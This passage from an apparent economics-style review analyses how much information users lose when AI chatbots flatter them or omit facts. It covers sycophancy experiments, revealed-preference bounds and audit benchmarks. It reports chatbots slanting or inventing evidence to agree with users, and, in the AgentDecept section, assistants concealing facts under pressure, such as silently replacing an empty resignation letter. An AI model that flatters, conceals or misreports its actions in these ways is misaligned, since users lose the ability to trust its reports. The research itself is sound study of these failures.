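| Evidence for the claim | 60% | 69% | 57% |
| Evidence against the claim | 40% | 43% | 31% |

A flattering chatbot provides strong evidence when it disagrees with the user and weak evidence when it agrees. If the user has voiced doubt, the chatbot mentions support for the claim only when it has nothing else to report, so the user can infer from that support that both pieces of evidence are favourable. Neither the flattering nor the impartial chatbot ranks above the other in the Blackwell order, and the same is true of the cautious and lenient assistants. A buyer who must be 65% sure of the claim before acting gains nothing from one impartial report, but can gain from the flattering chatbot's report by voicing doubt first.

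Chandra and colleagues also simulated informed users, who know the chatbot's strategy but have to infer π from the conversation, starting with every value equally likely. These users reached false certainty much less often than naive ones. However, when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still reached it significantly more often with a chatbot that could invent evidence than with an impartial one. At higher values of π, the flattery became obvious and they stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that selected true evidence misled them more than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

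There is a limit to how often this can happen, because someone who understands the chatbot correctly and is 99% sure of something is wrong at most 1% of the time. So when a claim is true, a user who starts at even odds can become 99% sure it is false in at most one case in 99, averaged over the chatbots the user considers possible. The rate can be higher for a particular value of π. But an informed user who becomes certain of a falsehood has had bad luck with the evidence, as can happen with any honest source, and the advice is still worth having on average. Chandra and colleagues stress that when a billion people use chatbots, even a slight increase in the rate could affect many of them.

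The naive user's position is more dangerous. In *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty* (1997), Morris and Shin compare the decisions made with and without a source of information by a person who knows the prior but not the true joint distribution of states and messages. They show that the source can then have negative value, and they give a necessary and sufficient condition for it to be valuable in every decision problem. Braghieri's *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* calls a person with such mistaken beliefs a biased decoder. The buyer who trusts invented verdicts is an extreme case. The correct response to those verdicts is not to change one's beliefs at all, so any change is an over-reaction, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake.

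Asking such users whether the advice helped would not reveal the problem. Whitmeyer points out that if we judge decisions by the user's own beliefs at the time, having some information never looks worse than having none. Users abandon their original plan only when they think they have found a better one.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Neither model shows how much real users correct for flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, provides some evidence from an experiment in which 1,510 American participants each made 10 of 30 decisions. Seven of the 30 had a correct answer, such as the size of a tax bill. Most of the others depended on the participant's preferences, such as how much money to give to a stranger.

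Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either went straight to the decision or chatted for a few minutes with one of two chatbots. One had instructions to behave like an ordinary consumer product. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The table compares each chatbot with no chat, and the effects on choices, errors and confidence are in standard deviations.

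| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising a point if it supports the user's leaning | 29 percentage points | 59 percentage points |
| Change in the gap between users with opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in average error on objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| The same, adjusted for differences between people and tasks | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Change in confidence on subjective tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

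Without a chat, the choices of people with opposite leanings were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, although 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

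Several results suggest that people were learning from the ordinary chatbot. They made smaller errors, and they converged more when it stated more checkable facts and, on objective tasks, when it mentioned a number close to the right answer. They did not converge more when they chatted longer, as they might have if the conversation had only given them time to think. These patterns within the chatbot group are correlations, because the content of individual conversations was not randomly assigned.

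In the puzzle experiment, Batista and Griffiths found an ordinary chatbot much worse than one that supplied unbiased examples. In this experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann found that having an ordinary chatbot was somewhat better than having none. These results are compatible because advice can lose most of its potential value and still be better than nothing. Calculating the share of value lost requires both comparisons for the same decision, and neither experiment made both.

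### Discounting the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which the user wants to estimate an unknown number. The chatbot has an honest estimate s but sends

m = s + βd

where d is +1 if the user leans towards a high number and −1 if they lean towards a low one, and β is the amount of slant. The user does not see β in a given conversation but knows its average and how much it varies. The best response is to subtract the average slant from the message, then average the result with the user's own estimate, giving the message a weight of

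w = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₐ² + σ_β²)

Here σᵤ² is the variance of the user's prior, σₐ² is the variance of the error in the chatbot's honest estimate, and σ_β² is the variance of the slant. Two users with opposite leanings move towards the same honest estimate, and the gap between them shrinks by a share w on average. The average slant makes no difference because users subtract it, as they can with a paid adviser's constant exaggeration.

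Variation in the slant does matter, because users can't tell it apart from an error in the chatbot's estimate. For squared error, the model implies that

lost share = σ_β² / (σᵤ² + σₐ² + σ_β²)

A user whose expectation of the average slant is off by δ loses more, because the error multiplies the value of the advice by 1 − δ²/(σᵤ² + σₐ² + σ_β²). The advice is worse than no advice when δ² is greater than the sum of the three variances. The table gives examples with σᵤ² = σₐ² = 1, which makes the honest estimate worth 0.5.

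| Actual slant | Slant the user expects | Value of the advice | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Always 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 | The same | 0.33 | 33% |
| Always 1 | None | 0.25 | 50% |
| Always 2 | None | −0.50 | 200% |

The model fits the main results of the experiment. Participants did not know that some chatbots had extra instructions to flatter them, so they would have discounted those messages too little. People who used AI less than weekly also converged less with the ordinary chatbot, as they would if they had not yet learned how much it flatters. For regular users, the slant may be fairly predictable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other language models, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Their average slant was close to the ordinary chatbot's and showed no significant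 trend since 2024.

But the model assumes that the slant is added to an honest estimate, so the estimate can still be recovered. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the user's hunch replaces the evidence, and even a perfectly informed user recovers nothing. Chandra and colleagues' selective chatbot falls between the two. Real chatbots mostly slant their advice by choosing which arguments to mention, so they are closer to the selective chatbot than to the additive model.

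### Convergence is not a measure of information

A chatbot could narrow the gap between users without informing them by telling everyone to choose the middle of the scale. The smaller gap is therefore not a reliable sign of how much users learned. On subjective tasks, good information might even widen the gap. Someone who dislikes risk and someone who enjoys it should react differently to learning that an investment is volatile.

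Advice can also be valuable without producing any convergence. Suppose two users like those in the last table start with estimates 2 apart, and each receives an unexpected slant of 1 towards their own side. The slant cancels the effect of the honest estimate, so on average the gap stays the same, but the advice keeps half its value as judged by each user's own prior. Convergence falls in proportion to the unexpected slant, while the loss of accuracy grows with its square, so a small unexpected slant reduces convergence much more than accuracy.

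In the experiment, the extra sycophancy similarly removed more of the convergence (about 85%) than of the improvement in accuracy (a fifth, or about two thirds after adjusting for people and tasks). Neither drop in accuracy was statistically significant at the 5% level. Confidence was no better a guide, since on subjective tasks it rose most with the more sycophantic chatbot.

To measure the lost information, the experiment would need another group of participants who received all the information the chatbot could give, without the slant. The no-chat group already shows how people do without advice. The present data are consistent with either a small or a large loss. If full disclosure reduced the average error by 0.15 standard deviations, the ordinary chatbot's reduction of 0.12 would mean that it lost about a fifth of the available improvement, but the loss would be about three quarters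 if full disclosure reduced the error by 0.5.

Conlon and Schwardmann had already listed 201 considerations for and against the choices in the 30 tasks. A full-disclosure group could read all the considerations for its task, along with the chatbot's best estimate of the answer where there is one. The researchers would also need to score each decision's payoff, because several objective tasks paid a bonus only for answers close to the correct one. A smaller average error might earn participants nothing if most answers were still too far off. People might also skim a long list, so the result could understate what the information was worth to an ideal user.

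### When users check only surprising answers

A user can discount flattery only if it is predictable, which depends partly on what causes it. The usual explanation is that people reward agreement when they rate answers during training. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that flattery could also arise from the way users check answers, without a reward for agreement.

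In their model, a company advertises how precise its AI system is, but the system may be less precise in the user's field. The user has to judge its precision from the answers and from any checks against the truth. The company chooses in advance how the less precise system will turn its best estimate into an answer, so that the system looks as much as possible like the advertised one. The user knows this policy. A precise system relies less on prior beliefs, so its honest answers are further from what the user expects. The company therefore has a reason to exaggerate the less precise system's answers by moving them away from what the user expects.

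Checking every answer at the same rate limits the exaggeration but never removes it. In one example, the advertised system's honest answers move 97% of the way from the prior to its evidence, while the actual system's move only 30%. The best policy multiplies the distance between the honest answer and the prior by 1.80 if users never check, by 1.19 if they check a quarter of the answers, and still by 1.06 if they check all of them.

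The direction can change if users check surprising answers more often. A check tends to expose the less precise system, because its answers are usually further from the truth. Users check answers near their prior less often, so those answers are safer for the company. In one such pattern, the rate of checking rises from zero to a quarter as answers become more surprising. The company's best policy is then to move about 85% of the system's assessments towards the user's prior and exaggerate only the most surprising ones.

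The policy never gives the same answer for two different assessments, so a user who knew that the system was the less precise one could reverse the shading and lose nothing. The loss comes from not knowing which system produced the answer. If both systems answered honestly, a user who only wants the best estimate would not need to know, because each answer would already be one. When the less precise system distorts its answers, the right correction for a given number depends on which system gave it.

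This loss is easiest to calculate when users never check, because the exaggerated answers then have exactly the same distribution as the advertised system's answers, and users can't tell from an answer which system produced it. If the two systems are equally likely, users do best to move about 78% of the way from the prior to the answer. For squared error, the lost share is about 7.5%. The loss from sycophantic shading would depend on the pattern of checking.

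Cheng and Reshidi take users' checking habits as given and do not test their model on real chatbots. But sycophancy might vary from topic to topic, because in their model it disappears both when the system is almost as good as advertised in the user's field and when it knows almost nothing there. In between, it depends on the system's precision and the user's checking. Someone who has learned how far to discount a chatbot's answers about tax may therefore discount its answers about medicine by the wrong amount.

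## Inferring lost information from users' choices

An experimenter knows what each participant read, but the owner of a car marketplace may know only which cars users bought after consulting an assistant, not what the assistant told them or what they learned elsewhere. The owner can still use the purchases to put bounds on how much the users knew. These bounds are wider when the owner knows less about the cars and about what users stood to gain or lose.

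### What purchases reveal

Suppose users considered 100 cars, half of them sound.

| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 35 | 5 |
| Not bought | 15 | 45 |

These choices are a garbling of what the users knew. A user who hears message m takes action a with some probability r(a | m), and the state can affect the action only through the message. The probability of each action in each state is therefore

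P(a | s) = Σₘ σ(m | s) r(a | m)

A user's choices are a noisy version of the message, meaning everything the user learned from any source, and the user's decision rule is the noise matrix. By Blackwell's theorem, the value of the choices in any decision problem is therefore a lower bound on the value of what the user knew.

Caplin and Martin (2020), in *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, call the probability of each state given the user's action the revealed posterior. Here the probability that a car is sound is 87.5% if a user bought it and 25% if not. For an ideal user, a revealed posterior is the average of the beliefs that led to the action, so it can conceal differences between those beliefs. For example, users might have had proof that 15 of the 40 cars they bought were sound, and been 80% sure of each of the other 25. Someone who needs 95% certainty could have acted on that proof,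 but not on the purchases, which give only 87.5%.

If the users are wary buyers, who gain 1 from a sound car and lose 4 on a faulty one, they gained an average of (35 − 4 × 5)/100 = 0.15 per car. They would have gained nothing without information and 0.5 with a report that revealed whether each car was sound, so the lost share is 70%. This figure is exact for ideal users, because they used everything they knew that mattered to this decision. Users who make mistakes may have known more, so for them 70% is an upper limit. The figure is sensitive to rare errors, since two more faulty purchases would raise it to 86%.

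The record does not separate the assistant's advice from the users' own knowledge. Users could have made the same purchases if the assistant had said nothing and a friend who knows about cars had inspected each car. If the users' own knowledge was worth 0.10, the assistant added 0.05 out of a possible 0.40, and lost 87.5% of what it could have added. Ideal users never do worse with advice, so their own knowledge was worth between 0 and 0.15, and the assistant lost between 70% and 100% of what it could have added. Users' prior knowledge makes the assistant look better than it was, while their mistakes make it look worse. An analyst needs to know what users would have chosen without the advice to separate these effects.

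### States without payoffs

An analyst who knows which cars were sound, but not what users stood to gain or lose, can infer something about the payoffs by assuming that the choices made sense. Caplin and Martin's condition is that users could not have done better by replacing every choice of one action with another. For all actions a and b,

Σₛ P(a, s) u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(a, s) u(b, s)

where P(a, s) is the share of cases with that action and state. At least one of the inequalities must be strict, which rules out a user who is indifferent to everything. Caplin and Martin prove that a payoff function can explain the choices of an ideal user with some source of information exactly when it meets this condition.

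For the 100 cars, the condition places the buyer's threshold c, the probability above which buying is worthwhile, between the revealed posteriors of 25% and 87.5%. Users bought 70% of the sound cars and 10% of the faulty ones, so the lost share is

0.3 + 0.1 × c/(1 − c) if c ≥ 0.5

0.1 + 0.3 × (1 − c)/c if c ≤ 0.5

The share of the value of full disclosure that users lost is lowest at c = 0.5, where it is 40%, and rises to 100% at both ends of the range. Without the payoffs, the analyst can therefore say only that users lost at least 40%.

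Ranking two assistants can be easier than measuring the loss from either. Caplin and Martin (2021), in *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for every source consistent with one set of choices to be worth more than every source consistent with another. Their earlier paper illustrates the problem with two ways of describing health plans. A premium plan has a better choice of doctors than a cheaper plan half the time, and otherwise only costs more. In their invented data, people choose the cheaper plan as follows:

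| | Same doctors | Premium plan has better doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal description | 80% | 20% |
| Plain-language description | 90% | 70% |

People's choices depended much more on the doctors with the normal description than with the plain-language one. The revealed posteriors for better doctors are 20% and 80% with the normal description, and about 44% and 75% with the plain one. The second pair lies inside the first, so the plain-language choices are a garbling of the normal ones. The normal description is therefore at least as good for every payoff function that fits the data, although the plain one looks better to anyone who thinks the cheaper plan is always the right choice. Caplin and Martin drew data for this kind of choice at random and found that about half the draws fitted an ideal user. In about two thirds of those, one description ranked above the other.

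With more states, we may be able to rank two sets of choices even when neither is a garbling of the other. In an example from Caplin and Martin, retold here with cars, users pick one of three cars, only one of which is sound. All faulty cars are equally bad, but users may value the sound ones differently. Each cell shows how many times out of 100 that car was picked when car 1, 2 or 3 was the sound one.

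| Users pick | With assistant F | With assistant G |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 20, 0, 0 | 10, 20, 20 |
| Car 2 | 0, 22, 18 | 5, 20, 0 |
| Car 3 | 0, 18, 22 | 5, 0, 20 |

F's users are always right when they pick car 1, but G's users are right more often when they pick car 2 or car 3. The general test compares the chances of each outcome. Let d(F, G) list how much more likely each outcome is with F than with G. For either assistant h, let dₕ(a, b) list how much more likely each outcome is when users who chose a keep that choice than when they all switch to b. F is at least as good as G for every payoff function that fits exactly when

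d(F, G) = Σ tₕ(a, b) dₕ(a, b)

for some weights t that are zero or positive, where the sum covers both assistants and all pairs of actions.

If such weights exist, F must be at least as good, because users prefer each choice they made to the alternatives. If none exist, some payoff function fits the data but favours G, by a standard result on linear inequalities (Farkas' lemma). In the example, F adds 10, 2 and 2 percentage points to the chances of getting sound cars 1, 2 and 3. F's users gain 20 points on sound car 1 by keeping car 1 instead of switching to car 2. They gain 22 points each on sound cars 2 and 3 by keeping those cars instead of switching to car 1. Multiplying these gains by the weights ½, 1/11 and 1/11 gives exactly F's advantage. Caplin and Martin estimate that, for problems of this kind, about 65% of the data sets that fit an ideal user allow a ranking without a garbling.

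Choices from different menus can narrow down the payoffs further. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) gives an example that can be retold with two cars, one of them sound. When users have to choose a car, they pick the sound one 80% of the time. When they can take a bus pass instead, they do so half the time, in cases where the better-looking car has a 60% chance of being sound. They sometimes choose a car that is only 80% likely to be sound. If a sound car is worth 1 and a faulty one 0, the bus pass must be worth between 0.6 and 0.8.

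That range allows for users who put more effort into learning when they face one menu than the other. If users can choose what to learn but every option takes the same effort, the bus pass is worth at least 0.7. If they have the same information with both menus, it is worth exactly 0.8. An analyst who can assume more about how users gather information can therefore infer more about the payoffs from their choices.

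Sometimes an analyst knows only that higher actions suit higher states, as when better cars deserve higher offers. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, proves that choices fit such payoffs, combined with information in which higher messages point to higher states, exactly when

P(a′ | s′)/P(a | s′) ≥ P(a′ | s)/P(a | s)

for every higher action a′ > a and higher state s′ > s. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property, applied to choices instead of messages. Suppose users make a high offer on 10% of faulty cars, 50% of worn ones and 90% of sound ones, and a low offer on the rest. The ratio of high to low offers rises from 1/9 to 1 to 9, so the choices pass. If users made high offers on 60% of worn cars but only 50% of sound ones, the choices would fail. The failure would not show whether the payoffs or the information broke the pattern,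 because Bhatt's test covers both at once.

### Choices without outcomes

The analyst often sees how frequently users take each action but not how this varies with the state. In an example from *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025), an analyst may know how often a judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who would reoffend.

Let ν(a) be the frequency of action a and p(s) the prior. For known payoffs, Doval and colleagues ask whether some joint table π(a, s) satisfies three conditions:

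Σₛ π(a, s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0 for all a and b

Σₐ π(a, s) = p(s) for every state s

Σₛ π(a, s) = ν(a) for every action a

The analyst can thus fill in the missing table in any way that matches both sets of totals and makes every action a sensible choice. If no such table exists, no source of information can explain the choices. For two states, Doval and colleagues reduce the test to one line. If action a is best when the probability of a sound car is between L(a) and U(a), the prior probability p of a sound car must satisfy

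Σₐ ν(a) L(a) ≤ p ≤ Σₐ ν(a) U(a)

Wary buyers who bought 40 of 100 cars could have started with any prior from 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88%.

The table shows how the range for the lost share depends on what the analyst knows about the 100 cars, assuming that users are ideal and that full disclosure would reveal the state.

| Known besides how many cars users bought | Lost share |
|---|---|
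| Every car's state, and the payoffs | 70% |
| Every car's state | 40% to 100% |
| The payoffs, and the states of the cars users bought | 57% to 100% |
| The payoffs, and that half of all cars are sound | 20% to 100% |
| The payoffs | 0% to 100% |

The third row is realistic because a marketplace may learn about faults in the cars it sold but not in those that users rejected. If none of the rejected cars was sound, full disclosure would have been worth only 0.35, and users lost 57% of that value. If many were sound, users lost much more. An analyst who also knows that half of all cars are sound can work out the missing numbers by subtraction and recover the 70% figure.

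In the fourth row, between 32 and 40 of the 40 purchased cars could be sound. With 32, the gains and losses cancel, so the information was worth nothing. With 40, users made 0.4 per car but missed 10 sound cars, or 20% of the value. If the analyst knows neither the prior nor the payoffs, any record of choices can be explained, as Doval and colleagues point out, because users might have been indifferent between all their options.

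With only two actions, choice frequencies can never prove that users learned anything valuable, because users might have been exactly indifferent whenever they departed from what they would have done without advice. Adding options can make such proof possible. For example, the buyer who can also get a warranty stays away if the chance that the car is sound is below 40%, buys with the warranty between 40% and 90%, and buys without it above 90%. Suppose only 30% of cars are sound, so the buyer would stay away without information. With advice, the buyer purchases 20% of cars without a warranty and none with one. Each purchase requires at least a 90% chance that the car is sound, so it is worth between 0.5 and 1. The buyer's information was therefore worth between 0.1 and 0.2 per car. Full disclosure would be worth 0.3, so the lost share is between 33% and 67%.

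Observing two decisions that a user makes with the same information can also narrow the estimate of what was lost. Doval and colleagues treat the two decisions as one problem, in which each action is a pair of choices and the payoffs are added together. Suppose the wary buyers who bought 40 of the 100 cars could also bet that a car would pass its next inspection, a bet worth taking only above 90% certainty. Suppose also that they took the bet on 30 of the cars they bought and on no others. They were then at least 90% sure of those 30 cars, and between 80% and 90% sure of the other 10. If half of all cars are sound, this narrows the range for the lost share on the purchases from 20–100% to 30–70%. A user who took the bet but declined the car would contradict the model, since anyone sure enough to bet is sure enough to buy.

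How often users take each action can also rule out a particular account of what they learned. Doval and colleagues show that, for any set of actions, users must choose from the set at least as often as they hold beliefs under which every best action is in the set. For example, the cautious assistant warns about 70% of cars, and wary buyers avoid those cars. If buyers avoided only 60% of cars, either they had different information or they were not ideal wary buyers.

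The consistency of users' choices is a poor substitute for knowing the outcomes. Someone who buys every car is perfectly consistent but may know nothing about any of them. For a symmetric choice between two options, *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) proves that if an ideal user's choices are less random in every state, their expected payoff must be at least as high in some state, but not necessarily in all of them. For example, the person who buys every car does very well when the cars are sound and badly when they are faulty.

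### Asking users which source they prefer

An analyst who does not know users' payoffs can ask them to compare sources of information. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (Whitmeyer, 2024) proves that a finite number of these comparisons can identify every action that is ever uniquely best for a user, and the beliefs at which each is best. The method works because splitting a message into finer ones helps a user only if the finer messages can lead to different actions.

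Suppose one source sometimes leaves a buyer 80% sure that a car is sound, while another splits those cases into 70% and 90%. If the buyer prefers the second source, their threshold is between 70% and 90%. If the same buyer gains nothing from a source that splits 85% into 80% and 90%, the threshold is at most 80%. For the record of 100 cars, these two observations narrow the estimated share of information lost from 40–100% to 53–70%, without the analyst learning the payoffs directly.

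Rankings don't show how much is at stake, because doubling every payoff leaves them unchanged. Whitmeyer shows that a few measured differences in payoff between sources are enough to set the scale. The lost share doesn't depend on that scale, so rankings alone are enough to find it for a buyer with a single threshold. However, Whitmeyer chooses the comparisons in the proof to suit a threshold that is already known, so an analyst who doesn't know the threshold would need to ask more questions to find it.

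Some users might have several decisions in mind. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give a test for whether a finite set of comparisons fits preferences that respect the Blackwell order and favour mixtures. If the comparisons pass, they also fit someone who values each source in several decision problems and ranks it by its lowest value. Suppose a couple consists of a wary buyer and a keen one. The cautious and lenient assistants are each worth 0.3 to a different partner and nothing to the other, so each has a lowest value of zero. A service that picks one of the two assistants at random, and says which, is worth 0.15 to each person, so the couple would prefer it to either one alone. An analyst who explained this choice with a single buyer's payoffs would calculate the lost share for the wrong problem.

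### Misread messages, mixed users and different questions

The analyst can sometimes tell when users do not follow Bayes' rule. Wary buyers who bought 70 of the 100 cars could not be following it, because at least 56 of those cars would have to be sound and only 50 of the 100 were. Buyers who trust a flattering assistant's invented verdicts buy half the sound cars and half the faulty ones, so their revealed posterior is 50%, which is too low for a wary buyer to buy.

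When the payoffs are unknown, an analyst can mistake a user's error in updating beliefs for a preference. Suppose a buyer needs to be 60% sure before buying, but moves only halfway from a prior of 50% to the correct posterior. This buyer buys only when the correct posterior reaches 70%, as an ideal buyer with a threshold of 70% would. An analyst who inferred the threshold from these choices would report a lost share of 53% instead of 45% for the record of 100 cars.

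Pooling users with different payoffs can be just as misleading. Suppose half the users are wary, with a threshold of 80%, half are keen, with a threshold of 20%, and all of them hear only the cautious assistant. The wary users buy 60% of sound cars and no faulty ones, while the keen users buy every car. Together they buy 80% of sound cars and 50% of faulty ones. The revealed posterior probability that a car is sound is then 62% after a purchase and 29% otherwise. These figures would fit a single ideal buyer with a threshold between them, although no user has such a threshold. The analyst would conclude that this buyer lost at least 70% of the value of full disclosure, when the wary users lost 40% and the keen users lost all of it.

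Caplin and Martin recommend separately analysing groups with different observable characteristics, and treating a failed consistency check as a sign that a group is too mixed. The pooled record here passes the check, so passing does not show that users are alike. They also suggest resampling the data to see whether a ranking holds despite chance variation.

Comparisons between assistants are unreliable if users ask them different questions. Suppose two assistants both behave exactly like the cautious one, and all their users are wary buyers. Of the cars users ask about, 50% are sound for the first assistant and 90% for the second.

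| | 50% of cars sound | 90% of cars sound |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff without advice | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average payoff with advice | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Average payoff with full disclosure | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Lost share | 40% | 90% |

Both assistants give the same messages with the same probabilities in each state, yet the second looks better when the analyst compares payoffs and much worse when the analyst compares lost shares. Caplin and Martin avoid this problem by assuming that the prior is the same under both sources. That assumption is hard to defend for real assistants, since people may use one for routine purchases and another when they already suspect a fault. Users' payoffs can also shape the questions they ask, which makes even a single assistant a different source of information for each kind of user. A mechanic, for example, might ask only about rust because everything else is cheap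 to fix.

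## Checking conversation records for what the assistant left out

A marketplace may know what its users bought without knowing what an assistant told them. The assistant's developer has an interaction log, the stored record of what users asked and what the assistant replied, but it rarely shows what users did next. The log can show that the assistant left something out, but working out how much the omission harmed the user requires information from elsewhere.

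### What a log contains

| Needed to calculate the lost share | In a typical log? |
|---|---|
| The assistant's message | Yes |
| What the assistant read | Only if the developer stored retrieved documents and tool results |
| What the user already knew or planned | Only what they typed |
| What the user finally chose | Rarely |
| What the user stood to gain or lose | Rarely |
| How things turned out | Rarely |
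| What the assistant would have said if the facts had been different | No |

After a conversation, a developer can change a fact in the stored documents, such as turning a passed brake test into a failed one, and run the same question again. Enough reruns would give the probability that the assistant sends each message in each state. This works only if the developer has kept the documents and the version of the model that answered. No similar method can recover the user's decision.

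Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, looked for users' purchase decisions in 317 conversations from a commercial database. In 67 of them, someone wanted help with a purchase, most often a hotel or a trip. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of the 67, but the user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18. None of those 18 users said that they had bought anything, would buy anything or had given up, so the share who went on to buy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Tannenbaum founded the company that owns the database, and an AI assistant labelled the conversations without human checks, but a few wrong labels would hardly change the conclusion that the decisions are missing from the records.

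Surveys don't fill this gap. Tannenbaum cites one in which 57.5% of people who use AI said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. We can't work out the chance of a purchase per conversation from that figure, because a 4% chance in each of 20 conversations would produce roughly the same result as a 16% chance in each of five.

Some users return to the conversation and report what happened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can weaken people's control over their own decisions, counts the AI as a cause only if the user makes the connection, as in "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired". Such reports are of little use for finding omissions, because a user who never learns of the missing fact can't report it.

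Researchers can learn much more by linking conversations to other records. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to a random half of certain doctors' patients before their visits to a large Chinese hospital, then matched the chats to the hospital's files. The chatbot attached cautions to about 70% of its general mentions of medication but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%.

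Even these records do not show whether the slant harmed patients. Chen and colleagues cannot tell how many of the avoided prescriptions were needed. Patients with access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but the result was only marginally significant, and some patients may have gone to another hospital. The comparison group had no chatbot, so the experiment measures the effect of the advice. Measuring the effect of its omissions would require a third group with a more complete chatbot.

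Researchers without such records have to ask people what they did. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, which suggests that such answers are an imprecise measure of real decisions.

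A questionnaire can also measure a change without showing whether it was for the better. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or in a static journal. The platform logged every message to the agent. In surveys, the agent's users were less committed to their plans afterwards, which is a loss only if those plans were good.

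### How audits judge omissions

Auditors can examine a reply without knowing the user's decision, but they need a rule for which omissions matter. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that turns such rules into tests. The paper defines a misrepresentation as material if correcting it would plausibly make a more than trivial difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides. For example, an assistant commits a misleading omission if it says a plan is approved when the documents make approval conditional on a safety review. An omission is acceptable if it creates no material false impression. The judge may compare the reply only with the facts and documents supplied for the test, so applying the rule to a real log requires the stored source material.

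For their main test, Fogliato and colleagues used 120 invented scenarios. Grok 4.3 played the user in conversations of up to six turns with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also judged the transcripts on ten criteria. A transcript passed only if it met every criterion that applied, and 82% did. This figure covers false statements and invented sources as well as omissions. When they repeated the test with other systems and other judges, the pass rates changed greatly:

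| Judge | Pass rate of GPT-5.5 | Pass rate of Opus 4.7 | Pass rate of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

No two judges ranked the three systems in the same order. Even judges with similar failure rates often failed different transcripts. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each failed about a fifth of GPT-5.5's transcripts, but they agreed on only 10 of the 36 that either failed. If each had failed the same number at random, they would have agreed on about four.

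The pass rule also magnifies small errors. If a judge wrongly failed honest transcripts 2% of the time on each of ten criteria, and these errors were independent, 18% of honest transcripts would fail. The same share failed in the main test, although nobody knows the judge's true error rate.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study assistants that carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email and shopping. Each of the 477 tasks puts the assistant under some pressure, for example with a corrupted file or a message threatening to withdraw its access. The researchers count an omission as concealment only if the assistant already knew the fact, the fact was material, and the report implied that it was complete or otherwise called for the fact. In one task, the user wanted to send a resignation letter, but the file was empty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a replacement, attached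 it and didn't mention the substitution.

The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first extracts exact quotations from the record to establish what the assistant knew, and notes the turn in which each appeared. The result of an action counts as known only from the next turn, because the assistant writes its message before it sees the result. The judge then decides from these extracts whether the assistant misled the user. It does this three times for each task, and at least two verdicts must agree.

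Across nine models, the judge reached a verdict on 4,080 runs and found deception in 424, or about 10%. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 69 of those 424 runs were classed as concealment, and most of the others involved an outright false claim. Zhang and colleagues count only the falsehood when an assistant both states a falsehood and hides the truth about the same fact, so the 69 cases understate how often users were missing a fact they needed.

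Neither study reports how well its judges agree with human raters. Zhang and colleagues mark doubtful cases for human review, but the marked cases have not necessarily been reviewed. Both studies also use situations designed to provoke misleading answers, so their rates don't measure how often omissions happen in ordinary use.

In their audits, Fogliato and colleagues count a misrepresentation even if the assistant later corrects it, while Zhang and colleagues drop it if the final report corrects it. Zhang and colleagues' rule is closer to a measure of lost value for a user who decides at the end of the conversation, while Fogliato and colleagues' rule suits a user who may act at any point.

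### Why a count of omissions is not a loss

The harm from an omission depends on what else the user has heard. Suppose an inspection report lists a cracked chassis and a failed brake test, and either would stop the wary buyer from buying. Omitting one does the buyer no harm, but omitting both may lead the buyer to buy the car and lose 4. If we only counted omissions, omitting both would look just twice as bad as omitting one.

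An assistant can also pass an audit while destroying much of the information's value. The cautious assistant's warning about a sound car with worn tyres may be true and create no false impression, but such warnings deprive the wary buyer of 40% of the value of full disclosure. Conversely, an adviser who always exaggerates by the same amount would fail an audit, even though a user who can subtract the exaggeration loses nothing.

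Counting an omission only if the assistant knew the fact makes sense for judging honesty, and it fits the broadest baseline for full disclosure. But under this rule, a fact the assistant never looked up doesn't count as a loss, however much the user needed it.

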